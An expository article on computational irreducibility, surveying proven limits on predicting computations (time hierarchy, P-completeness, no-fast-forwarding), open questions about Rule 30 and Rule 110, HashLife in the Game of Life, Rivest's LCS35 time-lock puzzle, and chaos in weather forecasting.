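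Zwirn and Delahaye left open the problem of proving that even one explicit system is irreducible. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) still described the existence of irreducible functions as an open problem and a rigorous proof as out of reach. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) contains a theorem that living things with several interacting "organic codes" are necessarily irreducible. That would be a remarkable result, since nobody has proved irreducibility even for Rule 110, whose rule fits in one line. The paper's general theorem that irreducible systems cannot be predicted quickly follows directly from its definition of irreducibility, as the paper acknowledges in its proof.

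### The time hierarchy theorem

Mathematicians have proved much more about the time a computation needs than about the path it must take. The main tool is the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Roughly, machines with more time can solve problems that machines with less time cannot. For example, if n is the length of the input, two-tape machines can solve some problems in order n² log² n steps that no two-tape machine can solve in order n² steps.

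The proof adds a time limit to the argument about the halting problem. Let D be a program that takes the text of any program as input and runs that program on its own text for at most 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the text. D answers "no" if the program answers "yes" within that limit, and "yes" otherwise. D always finishes, but it needs more than 2ⁿ steps because running another program adds overhead.

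Suppose a program Q always gave the same answers as D in n³ steps. When D receives Q's text, it runs Q to the end before the clock stops it and then gives the opposite answer, which contradicts the assumption. For short texts n³ can exceed 2ⁿ, but we can pad Q's text with unused instructions until it is long enough. The same argument works for every polynomial, so D solves a problem in exponential time that no program can solve in polynomial time.

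The physicist Seth Lloyd applied this argument to decision-making. Krumm and Müller report that he concluded that any general method for finding out what a decider will decide within time T must sometimes take longer than T.

We can now derive a limit on predicting universal automata. An automaton can simulate a universal Turing machine one step at a time, with each cell holding one square of the tape and the cell at the head's position also holding the head's internal state. The prediction problem is to find the state of one cell at step T, given the starting row, the cell's position and T in binary. The input can be short even if T is huge, because writing T takes only about log₂ T digits.

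Suppose some method could answer every such question in time polynomial in the question's length. We could then choose a starting row that makes the automaton run D on a text of length n and leave the answer in an agreed cell. D finishes within a fixed power of 2ⁿ steps, so T has at most a fixed multiple of n digits. The method would then give D's answer in time polynomial in n, which is impossible. So no polynomial-time method works for every starting row.

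*Metastability-Containing Turing Machines* (2026) states a standard result that deciding whether a machine halts within T steps, with T written in binary, is *EXPTIME-complete*. This means that a machine can solve the problem in exponential time and that every other problem solvable in exponential time translates into it.

This result needs no unproved assumption. It confirms Wolfram's 1985 argument for an exponential gap between simple and universal automata, provided that the predictor must handle every starting row. The hierarchy theorem also limits smaller speedups. Zwirn and Delahaye use it to show that no method speeds up a universal Turing machine with several tapes by much more than a factor of log² n. The limit is looser for an automaton that emulates other machines slowly. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) gives an upper bound of order t³ log t on the steps that Rule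 110 needs to run t steps of a Turing machine, and mentions an unpublished improvement to t² log t. With a slowdown that large, a method that predicted T steps of Rule 110 in order √T steps would not contradict the hierarchy theorem.

All of this concerns the worst case, the hardest starting states of a given size. In *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) object that the usual measures of complexity don't capture Wolfram's notion at all, because they describe how running time grows with the input, whereas he asks about a run from one fixed starting state. But the step number can serve as the input. We can build a machine that starts from a blank tape and runs D on every possible text in turn, shortest first, with a fixed time slot for each length. We can then quickly compute the step T at which the machine will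 display the answer for a given text. A method that found the answer at step T in time polynomial in the number of digits of T would again solve D's problem faster than is possible. This machine therefore has no such shortcut, even though it has only one starting state. But we designed it to have none, so this result doesn't show whether Rule 30 has one.

### Gorard's slowdown theorem

*The Slowdown Theorem* (Gorard, 2018) uses a similar diagonal argument and claims to prove irreducibility for a large class of physical systems, each containing a Turing machine connected to an experiment. In Gorard's main example, the machine aims a cannon that fires a particle at a sharp wedge, and the particle bounces up or down. He assumes that every such system has a predictor that finds the outcome in fewer steps. He then describes a machine that consults the predictor for its own system and produces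 the opposite outcome. The predictor is wrong about this system, so he concludes that at least one such system is irreducible.

Gorard's proof has a gap. It assumes only that each system has *some* predictor, which may differ from one system to the next, but the proof needs to build a machine that contains the predictor. We can do this if one predictor works for all systems, because we can fix the predictor before designing the machine. If each system has its own predictor, that predictor depends on the machine inside the system, so we can't use it as a part when we design the machine. Without this step, the argument shows at most that no single predictor is faster for every system, which is roughly what already follows from the hierarchy theorem.

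Gorard's definition of irreducibility is too strict. It counts a computation on one fixed input as reducible if another machine gets the same result in even one step fewer. Since the input is fixed, the other machine can simply print the answer, so every computation that takes longer than that is reducible. For example, adding a thousand idle steps to any machine makes its computation reducible, because removing them gives the same answer sooner. Gorard concedes that speeding up the cannon experiment seems obviously possible, such as by moving the detectors closer together, but he concludes from his theorem that no such optimisation is possible. It is more reasonable to conclude that something is wrong with the theorem.

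Gorard also infers that the outcome of such an experiment can be undecidable, because the computation can take arbitrarily long. But he assumes a Turing machine can compute the outcome, so running that machine decides it, however long it takes.

*A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (2023) describes irreducibility as the case in which the complexities of successive computations add up, so combining them saves no work. It also asserts that a straightforward diagonal argument proves every Turing-complete computation irreducible. That holds only for prediction methods that must work for all starting states, since Rule 110 is Turing-complete but easy to predict from an all-white row.

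### P-completeness

The exponential gap arises because a large number of steps, T, can be written in few digits. If we write T as T strokes instead, simulation takes time polynomial in the size of the input. We can then ask whether many processors working at once could get the answer much sooner.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time. NC is the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve together in *polylogarithmic* time, meaning a fixed power of log n, where n is the input size. A problem is *P-complete* if it is in P and a computation that uses only logarithmic memory can translate every problem in P into it. If one P-complete problem were in NC, all of P would be. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in P are not in NC, but nobody has proved it.

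The standard example of a P-complete problem is finding the output of a circuit of logic gates from its inputs. It is P-complete because we can convert any Turing machine run of t steps into a circuit with order t layers. To show that predicting an automaton is P-complete, one can build arbitrary circuits into its starting states. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* does this for automata in which each cell takes the majority state of its neighbourhood. *Nontrivial Turmites are Turing-universal* (2017) proves a similar result for predicting whether a "turmite", a Turing machine that moves around on a grid, visits a given cell before time t.

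Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, report that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. Researchers had previously known this only for one-dimensional nearest-neighbour automata with at least four colours. The result depends on their polynomial bound on Rule 110's slowdown, because the older construction would have made the translated problem far too large. P-completeness implies that, unless P = NC, no polynomial number of processors can predict Rule 110 in polylogarithmic time from every starting state.

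*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) claims more than this. It infers from Rule 110's universality that computing a cell in row N requires simulating every step in sequence. But the argument from P-completeness covers only the worst case and assumes that P and NC differ, which is believed but unproved. It also allows moderate savings from computing several steps at once, an approach Wolfram considered. For a run of a billion steps, a table with 2³⁰ (about a billion) entries could map each pattern of thirty neighbouring cells to the colours of the middle ten cells ten steps later. With enough processors to look up all parts of the row at once, the simulation could advance ten steps at a time. A longer run would justify a larger table and longer jumps. This saves only a factor of order log t over t steps, but the processors don't have to go through every step in sequence.

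### Problems with no fastest method

Zwirn's definition assumes that there is a best method to compare others with. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no best method. For any computable amount of speed-up, however large, there is a yes-or-no problem such that for every program that solves it, another program is faster by at least that amount on all but finitely many inputs. For example, there is a problem for which any program that takes 2ᵗ steps can be replaced, on all but finitely many inputs, by one that takes at most t steps, and that program can be improved on in the same way.

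A problem can therefore be very hard even though every method of solving it has a shortcut. Blum constructed his problems to have this property, and Zwirn notes that most researchers expect natural problems to have a best method, up to a constant factor. Zwirn restricts his definition to functions that have one. For elementary automata, he points out that listing n growing rows takes order n² steps, which simulation achieves. This proves that simulation is the best way to produce all the rows, but there may still be a faster way to produce only the last one.

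### Fast-forwarding quantum systems

The state of an isolated quantum system changes according to a matrix called its Hamiltonian. In 2007, Dominic Berry, Graeme Ahokas, Richard Cleve and Barry Sanders proved that no general method can compute the state after time t with effort that grows more slowly than t, even on a quantum computer. This result is called the no-fast-forwarding theorem.

Their proof hides a string of N bits in the Hamiltonian. A particle travels along a pair of parallel tracks and changes track wherever the hidden bit is 1. After a time proportional to N, the track on which it arrives shows whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Earlier work had shown that a quantum computer must look up at least N/2 of the bits to determine this. A simulation of the particle that used far fewer lookups would also give the answer, so no such simulation can exist.

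The theorem applies only to methods that learn about the Hamiltonian by looking up its entries, so it does not rule out shortcuts when we know more about the Hamiltonian's structure. Yosi Atia and Dorit Aharonov showed in 2017 that quantum computers can fast-forward some families of Hamiltonians exponentially. In one family, the Hamiltonian is a sum of terms that each affect only a few particles and that *commute*, meaning that their order makes no difference. A quantum computer can then apply each term for the whole time t at once, instead of alternating between terms in small steps. Another family describes fermions, such as electrons, that do not interact with one another.

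### What is proved, and for which starting states

| Systems | Starting states | What is proved | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive automata, such as Rule 90 | All | A shortcut exists | None |
| Systems that meet Zwirn and Delahaye's definition | One fixed state, all step numbers | No method beats simulation by more than a constant factor | That any such system exists |
| Universal automata that emulate Turing machines efficiently, step number in binary | Worst case | No method runs in time polynomial in the input's length | None |
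| A machine built to run the diagonal program D on every text | One fixed state, infinitely many step numbers | No method runs in time polynomial in the number of digits of the step number | None |
| Rule 110, step number counted towards input size | Worst case | Polynomially many processors cannot predict it in polylogarithmic time | P and NC differ |
| Blum's specially constructed problems | All but finitely many inputs | Every method has a much faster rival | None |
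| Quantum systems known only through lookups | Worst case | The number of lookups grows at least in proportion to time | None |
| Rule 30 | One black cell | Neither a shortcut for the centre cell nor its absence | – |

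## Simple programs with no known shortcut

Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is irreducible, so the belief that it is rests on weaker evidence, mainly that people have looked for a shortcut and not found one. Such evidence is stronger for some systems than for others. A good enough parallel method for Rule 110 would overturn a widespread belief about computation in general. In Conway's Game of Life, one program can often, but not always, skip ahead by enormous numbers of steps. Repeated squaring modulo a large number has a shortcut, but only someone who knows a secret can use it.

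### Rule 30

Wolfram offered $30,000 in total for answers to three questions about the centre column of the pattern that Rule 30 grows from one black cell. The first is whether the column ever becomes periodic, meaning that from some step onwards it repeats one block of colours forever. The second is whether black and white occur equally often in the long run. The third is whether computing the nth cell takes at least order n operations.

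Only the third question is directly about shortcuts. If the column became periodic, it would have one, since the remainder of n divided by the period would give the colour. But a column can be easy to predict without ever repeating. Wolfram cites Rule 161, whose centre column has white cells where n is a power of two. That column never becomes periodic, yet the colour is easy to read from the binary digits of n. Equal frequencies don't make a sequence hard to predict either. In the Thue–Morse sequence, the nth term is 1 if n has an odd number of 1s in binary and 0 otherwise, so both values are equally common and each term is trivial to compute.

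The third question also sets a low threshold, of order n operations. Simulation has to fill in the roughly n²/2 cells that can influence the nth centre cell, or 5 × 10¹¹ cells for n = 1,000,000. A method that needed only a million operations would be a large shortcut, yet the answer to the prize question could still be yes. Wolfram calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary. In 2019 he knew of no method that took order n^γ operations for any γ below 2.

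Some of the pattern is easy to skip because the diagonals on its left side are periodic. Over the first 100,000 steps, the boundary between this orderly region and the disorder to its right moved left by about 0.252 cells per step. If that continues, the orderly region covers about 30 per cent of the cells needed to compute the nth centre cell. Skipping all of it would leave about 70 per cent of the work, which is still of order n².

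#### The computed evidence

The centre column shows no sign of periodicity in a billion steps, and the colours remain nearly equal in number. For comparison, the last column of this table gives the typical difference between heads and tails in that many tosses of a fair coin, which is about the square root of the number of tosses.

| Cells counted | Black | White | Difference | Typical for a fair coin |
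|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 481 | 519 | 38 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,768 | 499,232 | 1,536 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 500,025,038 | 499,974,962 | 50,076 | 31,623 |

Longer blocks look random too. Wolfram found that every possible block of 22 cells occurs in the first 59 million steps. There are about 4.2 million such blocks, and seeing them all in a series of coin tosses would take roughly 66 million tosses on average. He also tried statistical tests, data compression and a neural network, but none helped predict the column.

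This is good evidence that the column has no simple regularity that shows up early, but much weaker evidence about what happens eventually. Wolfram describes a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then seems to stay at one value forever. He also recalls an example from number theory, where a standard estimate of the number of primes below n always appears to be too high. Nobody has found a value of n for which it is too low, but mathematicians have proved that there is one below 10³¹⁷. Rule 30's column could also behave differently after the first billion steps, although nothing in the data suggests that it will.

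#### What mathematicians have proved about its columns

The first question has seen the most progress. In 1986, Erica Jen proved that no two columns of Rule 30 can both become periodic. The argument is short for adjacent columns. Rule 30 sets a cell's next colour by copying or reversing its left neighbour's colour, depending on the current colours of the cell and its right neighbour. Those two colours and the cell's next colour therefore determine the left neighbour's colour. This means that two adjacent columns determine the column to their left, then the next one, and so on.

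Suppose two adjacent columns both repeat every p steps from step T onwards. Then every column to their left does the same. But the column d places to the left of the starting cell is white until step d, when the edge of the pattern reaches it and turns it black. If d is larger than T + p, this column is white for a full period after step T, so it would have to stay white forever, which contradicts its turning black at step d. The argument requires two adjacent columns, and nobody has found a way to make it work with the centre column alone.

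Condrey (2026) proves in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that no column can stay the same colour forever if the starting row has a finite, non-zero number of black cells. This rules out the simplest kind of periodicity for a single column. The proof uses the same sideways property: the right half of a row and the whole future of its centre column together determine the left half. If the centre stays white forever, the left half must contain infinitely many black cells, unless the whole row is white. But a row that grows from finitely many black cells only ever contains finitely many. A column can't stay black forever either, because a black cell stays black under Rule 30 only if its left neighbour is white. The column to the left would therefore have to stay white forever, which the first part of the proof rules out.

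Condrey credits Jen with ruling out a permanently black column earlier, and his paper adds an exact limit on how long a constant stretch can last. If all the black cells in a row lie within w places of the centre, the centre column can keep one colour for at most w + 2 consecutive cells, starting with the one in that row. At step t of the standard run, the black cells lie within t places of the centre, so a constant stretch starting at step t has at most t + 2 cells. This still allows much longer stretches than one would expect from coin tosses.

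The next case, a column that eventually alternates with period two, remains open, as does every longer period. Das (2022) claimed in *Rule 30* to have solved the whole first problem analytically, but Condrey still treated it as unresolved in September 2026. AI systems have begun to solve open problems in mathematics, but there is no report of an accepted solution to any of the three prize problems, by AI or by people.

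On the second question, there is a proof for a different starting state. If each cell in the starting row is independently black or white with equal probability, then every later cell is black with probability exactly one half. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) derives this from a lemma that is false as stated. According to the lemma, if two bits are combined to give 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, the result is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whenever one of the bits is, even if the two are dependent. But combining a bit with itself always gives 0.

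The theorem is nevertheless true. After t steps, the leftmost cell that can influence the centre is the one that started t places to its left. Changing that cell's starting colour always flips the centre, whatever the other cells are. Since an independent coin toss sets that colour, the centre is equally likely to be either colour. The argument does not apply to a run that starts from a single black cell, because none of the starting colours are random.

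#### Limits on one kind of shortcut

A partial result on the third question concerns formulas like those for additive rules. Rule 150, for example, makes a cell black if an odd number of the three cells above it are black. In the column next to its centre, the nth cell is black if n ends in an odd number of zeros in binary. A machine with a few internal states can determine the cell's colour by reading the binary digits of n once, starting from the lowest. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* shows that a machine of this kind needs at least 8,191 states to produce the centre column of Rule 30.

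The proof uses the first 131,072 cells. It takes 8,191 regularly spaced subsequences of the column, such as every second cell or every fourth cell, and checks that they all differ from one another. The machine must be in a different state for each, so it needs at least 8,191 states. The test could not have given a higher minimum because it compares only 8,191 subsequences, and more data might well raise it. The result rules out very small machines of this type, but not large ones or methods whose memory grows with n.

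Proving that no fast method of any kind exists is much harder. Wolfram notes that almost all known lower bounds on explicit computations are weak, essentially just the time it takes to read the input. For the nth cell, that time is of order log n, far less than n. A positive solution to the third problem would therefore need a kind of argument that complexity theorists don't yet have for problems like this.

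### Rule 110

Rule 110 is no more complicated than Rule 30. A 0 changes to 1 if the value on its right is 1, and a 1 changes to 0 if the values on both sides are 1 (Cook, 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). Much more is known about Rule 110 than about Rule 30, because Rule 110's patterns contain distinct moving structures that can serve as parts of a machine.

Cook's proof of universality uses an intermediate device called a *cyclic tag system*. It consists of a string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of words used in turn. At each step, we delete the first symbol of the string. If it was a 1, we add the current word to the end, and if it was a 0, we add nothing. Then we move to the next word on the list, returning to the first after the last.

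Suppose the list is 10, 011 and the string is 1. At the first step we delete the 1 and add 10, which gives 10. At the second we delete the leading 1 and add 011, which gives 0011. At the next two steps we delete the two 0s and add nothing, which leaves 11. At the fifth step the word is 10 again, so we get 110.

*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) divides Cook's proof into two results. First, some cyclic tag system can simulate a universal Turing machine. Second, Rule 110 can simulate a large class of cyclic tag systems that includes a universal one. For the second result, Cook used small structures that travel at fixed speeds across a regular background pattern and collide in predictable ways. One group in the middle represents the string. Others arrive from the right, repeatedly carrying the list of words, and a collision with the next symbol determines whether the current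 word survives. Structures arriving from the left turn the surviving words into new symbols of the string.

The starting row therefore needs a central pattern with a pattern on each side that repeats forever. Such a row isn't a finite set of black cells on a white background, and tossing coins would be unlikely to produce it. An automaton also has no instruction to halt, so the undecidable questions about it take a different form. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) cites one from Cook's work, which is whether a particular kind of moving structure, labelled F, will ever appear, given the middle part of the starting row.

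#### Many processors

In 2006, Neary and Woods published their proof that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. Cook's original translation was too slow because it went through an older kind of tag system that in effect wrote a Turing machine's tape contents as a number in tally marks. A tape with 100 binary digits could then require about 2¹⁰⁰ marks. Neary and Woods found a way to translate Turing machines into cyclic tag systems with only a polynomial increase in time. The remaining step was already fast, since Rule 110 simulates cyclic tag systems in linear time, as *Small weakly universal Turing machines* notes.

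A predictor with one processor for every cell can update a whole row at once, so it takes a million rounds to simulate a million steps. Because prediction is P-complete, adding processors probably can't always cut the number of rounds to a fixed power of log t, where t is the number of steps. For a million steps, the square of log t is only about 400. But P-completeness doesn't rule out a method that needs about √t rounds, which would be 1,000 here. It also sets no lower bound on the total work, so a single processor might conceivably predict t steps in far fewer than t² operations.

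The evidence that Rule 110 has no shortcut is in one respect much better than the evidence for Rule 30. If a parallel algorithm could predict t steps of Rule 110 in time bounded by a fixed power of log t, every problem in P would have a similarly fast parallel algorithm, including evaluating logic circuits and solving linear programs. Many people have had practical reasons to look for such algorithms, and their failure to find them is also evidence against a shortcut for Rule 110. Nobody has linked Rule 30 to other hard problems in this way, and Wolfram doubts that Cook's approach could work for it because its patterns have no obvious modular parts.

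### The Game of Life and HashLife

In Conway's Game of Life, each cell of an endless square grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and any other live cell dies. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life. The Game of Life is universal, so it can't have a general shortcut, but in practice programs often predict it much faster than they could by updating every cell.

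Bill Gosper's method, now called HashLife, relies on the fact that influence travels at most one cell per step (Gosper, 1984, *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces*). A block of 8 by 8 cells therefore determines its central 4 by 4 cells two steps later, whatever lies outside the block. More generally, a block 2ᵏ cells wide determines its central square, which is half as wide, 2ᵏ⁻² steps later. HashLife computes this result once, stores it with the block, and looks it up whenever an identical block appears at another place or time.

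To get the result for an 8 by 8 block, the program takes nine overlapping 4 by 4 blocks within it. Each gives a 2 by 2 square one step later, and together these make a 6 by 6 square. The program then takes four overlapping 4 by 4 blocks in that square and advances each by another step. The results form the central 4 by 4 square two steps after the start. The program handles larger blocks the same way, using 13 results from blocks of half the width. Each doubling of the width also doubles the number of steps covered.

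#### Where it leaps ahead

An empty square 2³² cells wide has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ cells, but all blocks of the same size are identical, so Gosper's representation needs only 33 blocks, one for each size from a single cell up. Advancing the centre of the square by 2³⁰ (over a billion) steps requires computing one new result for each of 31 block sizes.

HashLife also works for patterns that are far from empty. Gosper tried it on a "puffer train", a moving pattern that leaves debris behind. After an initial explosion settled down, the program ran the pattern for several million steps, doubling its speed every two or three minutes. In *An Algorithm for Compressing Space and Time*, Rokicki (2006) ran the breeder, a pattern whose population grows with the square of the number of steps. HashLife reached step one trillion in less than a second, much less time than the computer would have needed to count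 to a trillion, and counted 1,302,083,334,180,208,337,404 live cells.

The breeder's population grows quite regularly. A trillion squared divided by 768 matches the count to nine digits. Someone who knew how the breeder works could have found a formula for its growth, but HashLife doesn't require that knowledge. It works on any pattern and saves time to the extent that blocks repeat.

If we adapted HashLife to one dimension, it would find the shortcut for Rule 90 even if the programmer knew nothing about binomial coefficients. For a block of 2ᵏ cells, the program uses the row only at steps that are multiples of 2ᵏ⁻². If the pattern starts from one black cell, all black cells in such a row lie at positions that are multiples of 2ᵏ⁻². A block contains four of these positions, so there are at most 16 different blocks of each size. A few hundred stored results would cover a million steps.

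#### Where it gains nothing

When blocks don't repeat, HashLife does the ordinary work and also stores and searches for results it never reuses. Rokicki reports that for most patterns, HashLife is slower than a conventional program during a warm-up period. According to the encyclopedia LifeWiki, complex patterns can also need a lot of memory.

This is because the number of possible blocks grows rapidly with their size. There are only 65,536 different 4 by 4 blocks, so each soon recurs even in a random-looking region. But there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different 8 by 8 blocks and about 10⁷⁷ different 16 by 16 blocks. In a random region, HashLife can therefore reuse results that cover a single step, but hardly ever those that cover two or more. Patterns in Life often settle into small, familiar debris, and HashLife then speeds up, but it would not speed up on a pattern that stayed disordered.

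Rule 30 seems to stay disordered. A million steps fill in about 10¹² cells, which is also roughly the number of possible 40-cell blocks. If these blocks are about equally common, as they appear to be, blocks much longer than 40 cells will rarely repeat. The stored result for a 40-cell block gives its middle 20 cells just 10 steps ahead. Wolfram likewise expects storing results would not speed up Rule 30 by much.

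HashLife certainly can't shortcut some patterns in Life, because Life can run the diagonal program D from the time hierarchy theorem. People use HashLife to run Turing machines built inside Life, as Rokicki mentions. Much of such a machine consists of identical parts doing identical things, so HashLife can avoid most of the work of simulating the machinery, but it can't in general avoid the work of the computation that the machinery performs.

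### Repeated squaring and time-lock puzzles

Cryptographers have a practical use for processes without shortcuts. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it before a chosen amount of time had passed. They needed a task in which each step has to wait for the previous one, because someone could break an ordinary code sooner by splitting the search among a thousand computers.

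The puzzle uses repeated squaring. The person who sets it multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n, and publishes n. The solver starts with a number a, squares it and takes the remainder on division by n, then does the same to each new remainder, for t squarings in total. The final remainder unlocks the message.

#### A small example

Let p = 11 and q = 23, so n = 253. Start with 2 and square 20 times. The successive remainders are

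4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71, 234, 108, 26, 170, 58, 75, 59, 192, 179, 163.

The answer is 163. Someone who knows only 253 and treats it as a number they can't factor has no obvious way to find that answer except by computing every remainder in between.

Someone who knows the factors can reduce the exponent first. Squaring 2 twenty times raises it to the power 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Euler's theorem implies that, modulo 253, powers of 2 repeat whenever the exponent increases by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 10 × 22 = 220. So we can replace the exponent with its remainder on division by 220, which is 56. That leaves 2⁵⁶ = (2⁸)⁷. Since 2⁸ = 256 leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 253, we can replace it with 3 and calculate 3⁷ = 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 163.

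The number of squarings hardly matters to this second person. For a million squarings, the exponent is 2^1,000,000, which again leaves a remainder of 56 when divided by 220, so the answer is again 163. A real puzzle needs a much larger n, because anyone can factor 253, and the first person would soon notice that the sequence repeats, since the 21st squaring gives 4 again. With a suitable n of several hundred digits, no known method can factor it on present computers, and the sequence takes far too long to repeat.

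#### LCS35

In April 1999, Rivest set such a puzzle for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, intending it to take 35 years to solve. It required t = 79,685,186,856,218 squarings modulo a 616-digit number n (The Register, 2019). Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved it on 15 April 2019. His computation took three years and three months, according to Rivest's *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019).

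A second team, Cryptophage, finished on 10 May 2019 after two months of computing, using chips configured for this task. These times suggest that Fabrot's program performed about 780,000 squarings a second and Cryptophage's chips about 15 million. The chips were roughly twenty times as fast, but they still had to perform all 80 trillion squarings. Rivest's forecast was wrong because he misjudged how fast people could perform the squarings, not because anyone found a way to skip them.

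Rivest himself could have computed the answer almost immediately. With the factors of the modulus, reducing the exponent takes about 46 squarings and computing the final power takes about two thousand more. A hacking contest later that year included an imitation of the puzzle with a modulus that contestants could factor. In *Time Capsule*, goulov and ice (2019) factored it and used Euler's theorem to find the solution without the long run of squarings.

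MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019) announced a successor puzzle that Rivest expects to take at least 15 years to solve. It has a 3,072-bit modulus and requires 2⁵⁶ squarings, according to ScienceBlogs' *ron rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019). That is about 900 times as many squarings as the previous puzzle required, and they would take about 150 years at the speed Cryptophage reached with a smaller modulus.

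#### Irreducible for whom?

Nobody has proved that the squarings have no shortcut for someone who doesn't know the factors of n. Rivest and colleagues wrote that repeated squaring "seems" to be intrinsically sequential and that they knew of no obvious way to parallelise it to any large degree. Someone might find a fast way to factor n, and a large enough quantum computer could do so with Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm. There might also be a way to skip squarings without factoring n.

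For the particular modulus in LCS35, a shortcut exists. A short program containing the modulus's two prime factors can compute any term of the sequence quickly. In the strict sense, then, the process was reducible during all the years Fabrot spent on it. But he had no practical way to find that program, so the process was effectively irreducible for him. Being cleverer would have helped him only if it had led him to the primes or to some other method.

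Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub designed a generator of random-looking bits that also works by repeated squaring modulo n, taking the last binary digit of each remainder. If factoring is as hard as most cryptographers believe, no efficient test can tell these bits from coin tosses, yet anyone who knows the factors of n can jump straight to the billionth bit. A sequence can therefore pass every statistical test that people are able to run and still have a shortcut. This means that Rule 30's success in tests for randomness is only weak evidence that it has no shortcut, though there's no reason to think it has a hidden key of this kind, since nobody designed it to have one.

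## Chaos and weather forecasting

Rule 30 starts from one black cell, so its starting state is known exactly, and the only obstacle to predicting it is the amount of computation. Weather forecasters don't know their starting state exactly, because satellites, balloons and weather stations measure the atmosphere incompletely and with small errors. The atmosphere is also *chaotic*, meaning that it follows definite laws but small errors in the starting state grow exponentially. Measurement error and the work of simulation are separate obstacles, so reducing one doesn't reduce the other.

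Chaos is different from computational irreducibility, though both make a system hard to predict. Some chaotic systems, including one of the simplest, have a shortcut that avoids simulating every step.

### A chaotic system with an exact formula

The *logistic map* replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then does the same to the result, and so on. Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.64, then 0.9216, then about 0.2890. The table compares this run with one that starts from 0.2001.

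| Step | Start 0.2 | Start 0.2001 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2001 |
| 4 | 0.8219 | 0.8235 |
| 8 | 0.4020 | 0.3708 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.2492 |
| 12 | 0.9999 | 0.7533 |
| 13 | 0.0002 | 0.7434 |

After 13 steps the two runs have nothing to do with each other, although they began only one ten-thousandth apart.

We can nevertheless skip straight to any step. Write x as sin²θ. Then 1 − x is cos²θ, and 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = (2 sin θ cos θ)² = sin²(2θ). Each step therefore doubles the angle, and n steps multiply it by 2ⁿ:

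xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ · arcsin √x₀)

This formula can be written as xₙ = sin²(π · 2ⁿφ), where φ = arcsin(√x₀)/π. Multiplying φ by 2ⁿ moves its binary point n places to the right. The whole-number part doesn't affect the result, because sin² repeats every π, so xₙ depends only on the binary digits of φ after the nth. It is above one half exactly when digits n + 1 and n + 2 differ. For x₀ = 0.2, φ begins 0.001001011 in binary. Digits 6 and 7 are 1 and 0, so x₅ is above one half, at about 0.585. Digits 8 and 9 are both 1, so x₇ is below one half, at about 0.113.

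Each step into the future thus requires about one more binary digit of the starting state. If x₀ is exactly one fifth, we can compute as many digits of φ as we like. The best methods compute n digits of φ in order n operations, times a few factors of log n. The formula is a shortcut because simulation would have to carry about n digits through n multiplications to reach the same step accurately, which takes at least order n² operations.

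But if x₀ is a measurement, we know only a limited number of its digits. A measurement accurate to 15 decimal places provides about 50 binary digits. After about 50 steps, we can't determine whether the result is above or below one half, either with the formula or by simulation, because both require digits that we haven't measured and that mathematical insight can't supply.

### An exact formula that is too slow

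The three-body problem is to predict how three bodies, such as a star and two planets, move under one another's gravity. For two bodies, Newton's laws lead to simple orbits that an astronomer can calculate directly. With three, the motion is often chaotic. In 1912 the Finnish mathematician Karl Sundman nevertheless found an exact solution, an infinite series that gives the positions at any time, except in some special cases where all three bodies may collide at once.

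Nobody uses the series for prediction, because it converges extremely slowly. In 1930 David Beloriszky estimated that matching the accuracy of astronomical observations would take at least 10^8,000,000 terms. Simulation takes far less computation, since even a computer that had taken one step every second since the Big Bang would have taken only about 4 × 10¹⁷ steps. So although the series is exact, it is not a shortcut. Even if it converged quickly, it would still need the starting positions and speeds to more digits than anyone can measure.

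### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Suppose the starting state has an error e₀ that doubles every d days. After t days the error is e₀ · 2^(t/d). If a forecast stops being useful when its error reaches some size E, its horizon is

T = d · log₂(E/e₀).

Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately reduces the initial error from e₀ to e₀/1000, which adds d · log₂ 1000, or about 10d, days to the horizon. A tenfold improvement adds only about 3.3d days. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) gives a doubling time d of about one day for errors as large as those in present forecasts. At that rate, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the horizon by about ten days.

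Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that better measurements cannot extend weather forecasts indefinitely, as this formula would allow, because errors at smaller scales grow faster. Air moves in eddies of many sizes, and an error in eddies of one size spreads to eddies twice as wide in roughly the time the smaller ones take to turn over. In a standard theory of turbulence, halving an eddy's width multiplies its turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

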